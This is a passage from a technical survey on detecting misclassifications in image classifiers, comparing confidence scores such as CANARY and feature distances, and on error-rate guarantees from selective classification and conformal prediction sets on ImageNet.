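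On ObjectNet, CANARY was never worse than the MSP, but it had the highest AUROC of the 20 scores on only one network, EfficientNet-B4. The best score on Swin-B and ConvNeXt-B was the relative Mahalanobis distance, which measures how much closer an image is to its nearest class than to the training images as a whole. Its AUROC on Swin-B was 0.822, compared with 0.809 for CANARY. However, its average AUROC over the 77 shifted sets was only 0.504 on ViT-B/16, no better than chance.

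Such swings are typical of pure feature distances. The ordinary Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class average had an AUROC of 0.807 on ConvNeXt-B but 0.423 on ViT-B/16, where it rated errors as more reliable than correct predictions more often than not. A user can't tell from a network's design which distance will work, so CANARY's small but dependable gain is more attractive than its size suggests.

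SIRC came closest to CANARY. The version based on the part of the features outside the main directions had a slightly higher mean AUROC on the ResNet-50 (0.8407), but on ViT-B/16 it was worse than the MSP (0.8471). It compares an image with all training images instead of those of the predicted class. It also has no weight to tune on validation errors, so tuning could explain part of CANARY's advantage, but probably not all of it. When Shin and Kim applied CANARY's way of combining scores to two other distances that ignore the predicted class, the result was worse than the MSP in six of eight cases.

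### Gains shrink when the MSP ranks well

Across the five networks in the table, the gain from CANARY rises steadily as the MSP's AUROC on ordinary images falls. Shin and Kim call this the headroom law. A user can therefore estimate from ordinary validation images whether CANARY is worth adding.

Accuracy cannot replace this measurement, because its rank correlation with the gain is only about 0.1 across the same five networks. Of two versions of ViT-B/16 with the same pretraining, the one with 84.5% accuracy has an MSP AUROC of 0.878, and CANARY adds 0.0008. The one with 85.1% accuracy has a lower MSP AUROC, 0.865, and CANARY adds 0.0042. The more accurate network gains more because its MSP ranks more errors badly.

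"Law" is a strong word for an approximate pattern in nine ImageNet networks, and Shin and Kim say they have not derived it. For example, MSP does about as well on DINOv2, a network that learned its features without labels, as on ConvNeXt-B (0.874 and 0.871), but CANARY adds 0.0019 on DINOv2 and 0.0045 on ConvNeXt-B.

Cattelan and Silva's logit repair also helps most on networks whose MSP ranks badly. On ordinary images, it raised another EfficientNet-B4's AUROC by 0.055, several times as much as any of CANARY's average gains. The 19 competing scores don't include the repaired MSP. CANARY may partly correct the same fault in the MSP, in which case its gain would shrink once the logits are repaired. This would be easy to test by replacing the MSP with the repaired score in steps 4 and 5.

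### Errors that look typical of the wrong class

CANARY cannot detect an error if the image looks typical of the wrong class. If a malamute's features resemble those of an ordinary husky, its distance to the training huskies is small and the classifier's confidence is high, so both parts of the score make the wrong answer look reliable. Shin and Kim acknowledge this limit and suggest adding other information, such as the distance to the decision boundary, which Yan and Weng use.

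This limit could matter more for very accurate classifiers. Confusions between similar classes make up about two thirds of the genuine errors that experts found in ImageNet classifiers with 89% to 91% accuracy, and these are the errors most likely to look typical of another class. This is an inference, because nobody has measured CANARY's results by type of error. The results for the largest network in the study, ViT-L/16 with 85.8% accuracy, are only weak evidence for it. CANARY still helped on average but was worse than the MSP on 11 of 77 shifted sets, by at most 0.0005.

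### A feature distance that made detection worse

*ShiftGuard* tested feature distance on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, which misclassified 708 of the 10,000 test images (92.9% accuracy). The paper used no shifted images, despite its title. It rescaled each feature to the same spread, then measured the distance from an image's features to the average features of its predicted class. A logistic regression then estimated the probability of an error from the MSP, the entropy and this distance.

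| Score | AUROC | Errors among the 5,000 most trusted | Errors among the 9,000 most trusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.923 | 8 | 283 |
| Entropy | 0.923 | 8 | 281 |
| Distance | 0.822 | 48 | 461 |
| MSP and entropy | 0.924 | 8 | 282 |
| MSP, entropy and distance | 0.881 | 34 | 286 |

The distance is informative, with an AUROC of 0.822, far above chance. But adding it to the other two scores lowered their AUROC by 0.042 (95% range 0.035 to 0.049). Nearly all of the decline came from the most trusted predictions, where errors rose from 8 to 34. A user who accepts the predictions for 90% of the images would hardly notice a difference.

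The range reflects random variation in the choice of test images but not in training, because there was only one training run. Even so, the loss is much larger than any of CANARY's average gains.

### Why the two studies disagree

The two studies differ in almost every part of their design.

| | CANARY | ShiftGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Classifiers | Five main ImageNet networks, 80.4% to 85.8% accurate | One CIFAR-10 network, 92.9% accurate |
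| Test images | Corrupted or otherwise shifted | Ordinary |
| Distance to | 100th nearest image of the predicted class | Average of the predicted class |
| Reference images per class | Up to about 1,300 | 86 to 98 |
| Combination | Logarithms of percentiles, one weight | Logistic regression on three rescaled scores |
| Fitted to maximise | AUROC | Likelihood of the observed errors |
| Errors available for fitting | About 7,100 to 9,800 | 76 |

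*ShiftGuard* must have given the distance more weight than was good for the ranking, because even a useless score does almost no harm when its weight is small enough. A weak distance alone would explain the lack of a gain, but not the loss.

The published coefficients show how this can happen. Consider two predictions with confidences of 0.999 and 0.99, where one other class has all the remaining probability. The second has ten times as much doubt, but the two are very close on the regression's scale because a few low-confidence predictions determine the spread of the MSP and the entropy. An increase of 0.09 in distance raises the estimated odds of an error as much as this tenfold difference in doubt. The standard deviation of the distance is 0.14, so ordinary variation in distance can easily reverse the order of the most confident predictions.

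CANARY's percentiles avoid this problem by spreading the confident predictions evenly. CANARY also chooses its weight for AUROC, so the weight can move close to 1 if the distance does not help. Logistic regression is instead fitted to estimate error probabilities. Adding the distance barely changed the quality of those estimates (a Brier score of 0.0535 compared with 0.0533) but made the ranking much worse. *ShiftGuard* lists the unsuitable objective and the skewed MSP as possible explanations but does not test them. Combining its saved scores using CANARY's method would test them directly.

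The type of network may explain why there was nothing to gain. Shin and Kim also tried CANARY on two convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-100, with 77.3% and 81.7% accuracy. The residual distance alone had an AUROC of only 0.55 to 0.57, compared with about 0.75 for ViT features on ImageNet. The fitted weights were 0.90 and 0.95, and the average gains on corrupted images were 0.0045 and 0.0011. A ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 is probably more like these networks than like a large ImageNet transformer.

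Shift in the test images may also explain why the results differ. A feature distance should be most useful for images unlike the training data, and *ShiftGuard* included none. The results are therefore compatible. They suggest that adding a distance is safe only if the combination method can give it almost no weight, and that this may be the right weight for ordinary images from a small, familiar dataset.

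Finding the right weight becomes harder as accuracy rises. At 99.9% accuracy, far above that of any classifier in either study, each half of the validation images would contain only about 25 errors, fewer than the 76 that *ShiftGuard* used. A user with so few errors might do better to fix the weight at 0.95 in advance.

### Class-wise embeddings for vision-language models

Distances between classes help much more when the classifier has not learned from the dataset's labels. Lin, Haghighat and colleagues (2025) use CLIP in *Intra-Class Probabilistic Embeddings for Uncertainty Estimation in Vision-Language Models*. They keep the 128 main directions of variation in CLIP's image features, whereas CANARY removes the main ones. For each class, they fit a normal distribution to the features of labelled training images. They calculate how well a new image fits its predicted class relative to the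 other classes, and average this with the MSP.

On ImageNet, this raised AUROC from 0.807 to 0.875 for a version of CLIP with about 62% accuracy. Ten labelled images per class were enough to beat the competing methods on a larger version of CLIP. The trained detector ViLU reached 0.895 from a similar starting point, but it needs a second network.

CLIP's large gain fits the explanation for CANARY's small gain. An ordinary classifier's last layer has already learned from the training labels how the classes differ in feature space, so a distance between classes mostly repeats information already in the MSP. CLIP classifies images by comparing them with texts, without having learned from those labels, so the labelled images add new information.

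The benefit of the added information depends on how closely the new images resemble the labelled ones. With the larger CLIP model, Lin and colleagues improved AUROC from 0.813 to 0.862 on ImageNet-V2, whose photographs are new but similar. On ImageNet-A, their method scored only 0.688, well below the plain MSP's 0.761. They gave the class distributions and the MSP equal weight on every dataset, so the method could not reduce the influence of the distributions where they no longer fitted the images.

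## Thresholds and prediction sets with guaranteed error rates

A confidence score only ranks predictions, but many users need a guarantee, for example that at most 2% of accepted predictions are wrong. Two methods provide one, using labelled images that the classifier was not trained on. Selection with guaranteed risk looks for a confidence threshold above which the error rate is low enough. Conformal prediction returns a set of classes that contains the true class at a chosen rate. Both guarantees hold even if the confidence score is poor, but then the first method accepts few images and the second returns large sets. The ImageNet results come from classifiers with about 70% to 89% top-1 accuracy.

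### Searching for a safe threshold

The obvious approach is to pick the lowest threshold at which the error rate on held-out images meets the target. This often fails on new images, because the measured error rate may be low by luck. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, replace the measured rate with an upper confidence bound. If a threshold accepts $n$ held-out images and $e$ of them are wrong, the bound is the $b$ that solves

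$$\sum_{j=0}^{e} \binom{n}{j}\, b^j (1-b)^{n-j} = \delta.$$

With a true error rate of $b$, a sample with so few errors would occur with probability only $\delta$. The algorithm then searches for the threshold:

1. Sort the $m$ held-out images by confidence.
2. Use the confidence of the middle image as the threshold, and count the accepted images and the errors among them.
3. Compute $b$ with $\delta/k$ in place of $\delta$, where $k = \lceil \log_2 m \rceil$ is the number of steps in the search.
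4. If $b$ is below the target, lower the threshold to accept more images. Otherwise raise it. Repeat on the remaining half of the range.

Each bound has a chance of at most $\delta/k$ of being too low, so the chance that any of the $k$ bounds is too low is at most $\delta$.

Geifman and El-Yaniv applied this to the maximum softmax probability (MSP) of two ImageNet networks, with $\delta = 0.001$. They used about 25,000 images for the search and as many for testing.

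| Target error rate | VGG-16, coverage | VGG-16, test error | ResNet-50, coverage | ResNet-50, test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 23.2% | 1.3% | 25.9% | 1.6% |
| 5% | 42.8% | 4.5% | 48.8% | 4.7% |
| 10% | 59.5% | 9.5% | 65.0% | 9.9% |

All the test error rates are below their targets, but the published bounds seem too low. At the 2% target, the ResNet-50 search accepted about 6,500 images with 105 errors. For those counts, the equation gives a bound of about 2.3%, but Geifman and El-Yaniv report 1.99%. A real 99.9% guarantee would therefore allow somewhat less coverage than the table shows.

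These networks are old. ViT-L/16-384 has much higher coverage, 61.9% at a 2% error rate, though this figure includes no allowance for chance. The search also fails when the ranking is bad, as with EfficientNet-V2-XL, whose MSP cannot meet a 2% target at any threshold. The algorithm returns the bound along with the threshold, so the user can see that the target was missed.

### How many images a low error rate takes

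If none of the accepted images is wrong, the equation reduces to $(1-b)^n = \delta$, so

$$n = \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln(1-b)} \approx \frac{-\ln\delta}{b}.$$

At 95% confidence, $-\ln\delta$ is almost exactly 3. Certifying an error rate below 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 accepted images with no errors, and certifying one below 0.01% takes about 30,000. The table shows how the number grows if there are some errors, or if the user searches over 16 thresholds, as the algorithm does with 50,000 images.

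| Target error rate | No errors | One error | Five errors | No errors, 16 thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 470 | 1,050 | 570 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 4,700 | 10,500 | 5,800 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 47,000 | 105,000 | 58,000 |

A user can avoid the penalty in the last column by choosing the threshold on one set of images and certifying it on another.

These numbers are minimums, and a good classifier may still fail the test. If the true error rate among accepted images is 0.05%, half the 0.1% target, a sample of 3,000 contains no errors only about 22% of the time. Higher accuracy doesn't reduce the number of accepted images needed, only the number that must be collected to get them.

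Wrong labels are another obstacle on ImageNet, because a correct answer to a mislabelled image counts as an error. EVA-02 gives about 1,400 such answers, many of them probably with high confidence, so trying to certify a 0.1% error rate against the original labels is likely to fail however good the classifier is.

### Sets of classes instead of single answers

When a classifier is uncertain about an image, conformal prediction returns a set of several classes. The set is guaranteed to contain the true class for at least a share $1-\alpha$ of images. Papers call this share "coverage", but they also use that word for the share of images a classifier accepts. The term "inclusion rate" avoids confusing the two.

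Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty Sets for Image Classifiers using Conformal Prediction*, describe the usual version, split conformal prediction. With the simplest score, it works as follows:

1. Set aside $n$ labelled images that the classifier has not trained on.
2. For each one, compute $s_i = 1 - \pi_{y_i}$, where $\pi_{y_i}$ is the probability the classifier gives to the true class. A high value means that the label surprised the classifier.
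3. Sort these values and take the one in position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$, counting from the smallest. Call it $\hat q$.
4. For a new image, return every class with a probability of at least $1-\hat q$.

With 19 calibration images and a 90% target, the threshold is the 18th lowest calibration value, because 20 × 0.9 = 18. If the new image comes from the same source as the calibration images, its value is equally likely to have any of the 20 possible ranks. It has an 18/20, or 90%, chance of being among the lowest 18, in which case the set contains the true class. This holds even if the classifier's probabilities are not calibrated. If there are no ties, the inclusion rate is also at most $1-\alpha+1/(n+1)$, so it is close to the target when $n$ is large.

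If $\hat q$ is 0.85, for example, the set contains every class with a probability of at least 0.15. An image with probabilities of 0.70 for "husky" and 0.22 for "malamute" gets both labels. If the highest probability is 0.12, the set is empty.

### When the classifier is more accurate than the target

Empty sets are unavoidable if a classifier's accuracy exceeds the target and the method hits the target exactly. Suppose the accuracy is 97% and the target 95%. The true class is then missing from the set for 5% of images, but the classifier is wrong on only 3%. For at least 2% of images, the true class is therefore missing even though it has the highest probability. If the most probable class fails to reach the threshold, so does every other class, and the set is empty. With $a$ the accuracy and $c$ the inclusion rate,

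$$P(\text{empty}) \;\ge\; P(\text{top class is true but not in the set}) \;\ge\; a - c.$$

An empty set never contains the true class, so at most $1-c$ of the sets can be empty, here 5%.

No ImageNet classifier reaches 97% accuracy, but prediction sets can still be empty when the coverage target is below the classifier's accuracy. Jang and Lee (2025), in *Quantifying and Improving Adaptivity in Conformal Prediction through Input Transformations*, tested a ViT-H-14 with 88.5% accuracy at an 80% target. Its sets contained 0.85 classes on average, so at least 15% of them must have been empty. Wang, Sun and Dobriban (2025), in *Singleton-Optimized Conformal Prediction*, used a 95% target, which is above the accuracy of every ImageNet classifier. With most methods, they found empty sets for fewer than 0.01% of images.

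The empty sets fall on the images where the classifier is least confident, so they act as a crude error detector. But this means harder images get smaller sets, when a user might expect larger ones. Jang and Lee sorted the test images into 50 equal groups by how much the classifier's output changed when they added a little noise. For the ViT-H-14 at the 80% target, the inclusion rate in the worst group was only about 1%.

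Adaptive scores are meant to give harder images larger sets. Adaptive Prediction Sets (APS) go down the list of classes from most to least probable and add up the probabilities. With $\rho(y)$ the total probability of all classes ranked above $y$, and $u$ a random number between 0 and 1, the set includes class $y$ if

$$\rho(y) + u\,\pi_y \le \tau.$$

The threshold $\tau$ comes from calibration images, as before. An obvious image gets a small prediction set because its top class already has most of the total probability, while an ambiguous image needs several classes to reach $\tau$.

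APS still produces empty sets, because the bound $a - c$ holds for any method that adds classes in order of probability. It mostly changes which images get them. If the top class has a probability of 0.99 and $\tau$ is 0.95, the set is empty whenever $u$ exceeds 0.96, which happens by chance for 4% of such images. Angelopoulos and colleagues point out that an ideal model used this way would return the right label with probability $1-\alpha$ and an empty set otherwise when the image fully determines the label. They conclude that very accurate classifiers should not aim for the same inclusion rate on every image.

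A simpler fix is to always include the top class. *Least Ambiguous Set-Valued Classifiers with Bounded Error Levels* (2016) proposes filling empty sets with an ordinary classifier's answer, or gradually lowering the thresholds until no empty sets remain, while adding as little ambiguity as possible. The second method can show that several classes were plausible for some of the images that had empty sets. If the top class is always included, the 97% classifier has an inclusion rate of at least 97%, so it meets a 95% target without further adjustment.

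A stricter target makes the sets useful again. At 99%, at least 2% of all images must have sets that contain the true class even though it is not the top class, and each of those sets has at least two members. In general, at least $c - a$ of the sets contain more than one class. However, a stricter target also makes the threshold depend on rare images. A 99.9% target needs at least 999 calibration images, since with fewer the position in step 3 exceeds $n$ and every set must contain all classes. Even with 20,000 images, only about 20 lie beyond the threshold. If most of those 20 are mislabelled, the threshold reflects label errors, and the sets may be very large.

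### Set sizes for strong ImageNet classifiers

At a 95% target, simply thresholding the probabilities gives strong classifiers prediction sets with few classes per image. The table gives results from Jang and Lee, who used 20,000 images for calibration and tuning and 20,000 for testing. SAPS is an adaptive score that uses only the highest probability and each class's rank. The last column shows the simple threshold's inclusion rate in the worst of the 50 difficulty groups.

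| Classifier | Top-1 accuracy | Mean set size, simple threshold | Mean set size, SAPS | Mean set size, APS | Worst group, simple threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 80.8% | 2.59 | 5.20 | 80.43 | 79.7% |
| Swin-V2-B | 83.9% | 1.88 | 2.97 | 23.89 | 84.3% |
| ViT-B-16 | 85.2% | 1.62 | 2.08 | 16.55 | 84.3% |
| EfficientNet-V2-L | 85.7% | 1.57 | 1.97 | 45.77 | 84.0% |
| ViT-L-16 | 88.2% | 1.34 | 1.65 | 23.75 | 80.7% |
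| ViT-H-14 | 88.5% | 1.31 | 1.62 | 18.98 | 83.5% |

Prediction sets from the simple threshold shrink steadily as accuracy rises, but APS sets are large and their size does not consistently fall with accuracy. Angelopoulos and colleagues attribute this to the unlikely classes, whose small probabilities are mostly noise. If the true class is among them for a few percent of calibration images, APS has to include many unlikely classes for other images too. Their remedy, RAPS, penalizes each class beyond the first few. For a ResNet-152 with 78.3% accuracy and a 90% coverage target, RAPS reduced the mean set size from 10.4 to 2.1.

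The training recipe probably also affects set size. *Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (2026) reports a mean APS set of 3.8 classes at the 95% target for a ResNet-152 with 78.3% accuracy. Jang and Lee tested a ResNet-152 with 82.3% accuracy, and its mean set had 62.8 classes. The two studies may have scaled the probabilities differently, but the gap is consistent with Cattelan and Silva's suspicion that some accurate networks give too much probability to classes they have effectively ruled out. Adding an energy term to the score reduced the average APS set over 16 networks from 8.0 to 6.9 classes.

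The share of sets with more than one class also matters, alongside mean set size, because even a two-class set may need a person to review it. Wang and colleagues designed a score that penalises any set with more than one class. For ViT-H-14 at the 95% target, it cut the share of such sets from 22.4% to 17.5%, while the mean size rose only from 1.29 to 1.36.

An extreme version of conformal prediction returns either the top class alone or all thousand classes. It returned all thousand for 13.5% of images, which amounts to declining to classify them. Wrong answers on the rest made up 5% of all images, or about 5.8% of those answered. Conformal prediction thus limits errors as a share of all images, whereas selection with guaranteed risk limits them as a share of accepted images. A user who declines most images needs the second guarantee, because the first could hold even if many of the few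 remaining answers were wrong.

### What the averages hide

The conformal guarantee holds on average over both images and calibration sets. With 1,000 calibration images and a 90% target, about half of all possible calibration sets lead to a true inclusion rate slightly below 90%. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) tests stricter versions on ImageNet, which aim to reach 90% for at least nine calibration sets in ten. In 6% of trials, one version's safety margin raised the threshold so far that every prediction set contained all thousand classes, which made the sets useless. Selection with guaranteed risk already protects against an unlucky calibration sample, because $\delta$ limits the chance of drawing one.

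Without assumptions about the data, no method can guarantee the same inclusion rate for every image and still return useful sets. In the table, the average inclusion rate is 95%, but some groups of difficult images have rates of only 80% to 84%. Jang and Lee reduced this difference by calibrating a separate threshold for each level of difficulty. For ViT-H-14, this brought every group within about three percentage points of the target but increased the mean set size from 1.31 to 1.79. Their measure of how well set size tracks difficulty becomes less informative as accuracy rises, and is undefined at 100% accuracy because the true class then ranks first for every image.

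The average also hides differences between classes. A method could include the true class for nearly every fire engine but miss many huskies. *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction with Many Classes* (2023) shows that a standard method with a 90% target can reach 89.8% average coverage on ImageNet without ensuring 90% for each class. Calibrating every class separately would fix this, but the ImageNet validation set has only 50 images per class. That is enough for a 95% target, which needs at least 19 images per class, but a 99% target needs at least 99. The paper instead groups classes with similar scores and calibrates each group together.

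Making prediction sets smaller or grouping related classes in them does not necessarily help the classes whose inclusion rates fall furthest below the target. *Enhancing Conformal Prediction via Class Similarity* (2025) tested a method that favours sets of related classes, including on an ImageNet ViT with 83.9% accuracy, and found that the largest per-class shortfall stayed about the same across the datasets. Such shortfalls are also hard to measure. If a class has 50 test images and a true inclusion rate of 95%, its measured rate has a standard error of about three percentage points, so the worst of a thousand classes will look bad partly by chance.

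Both kinds of guarantee depend on future images resembling the calibration images. Angelopoulos and colleagues kept the 90% inclusion rate on ImageNet-V2, the newly collected photographs, but only by calibrating on images from that set. RAPS sets for the ResNet-152 grew from 2.1 to 5.7 classes, so the old threshold would almost certainly have given a rate below 90%. *Are foundation models for computer vision good conformal predictors?* (Fillioux, 2024) reports that APS kept its average inclusion rate in several difficult but realistic settings. This is encouraging for large pretrained models, but it does not guarantee the same result in other settings.

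Low target error rates leave little room for such changes. One more error per thousand accepted images raises a 5% error rate only to 5.1%, but doubles a rate of 0.1%. Confirming that a 0.1% guarantee still holds on the new images takes at least 3,000 more accepted images with reliable labels.
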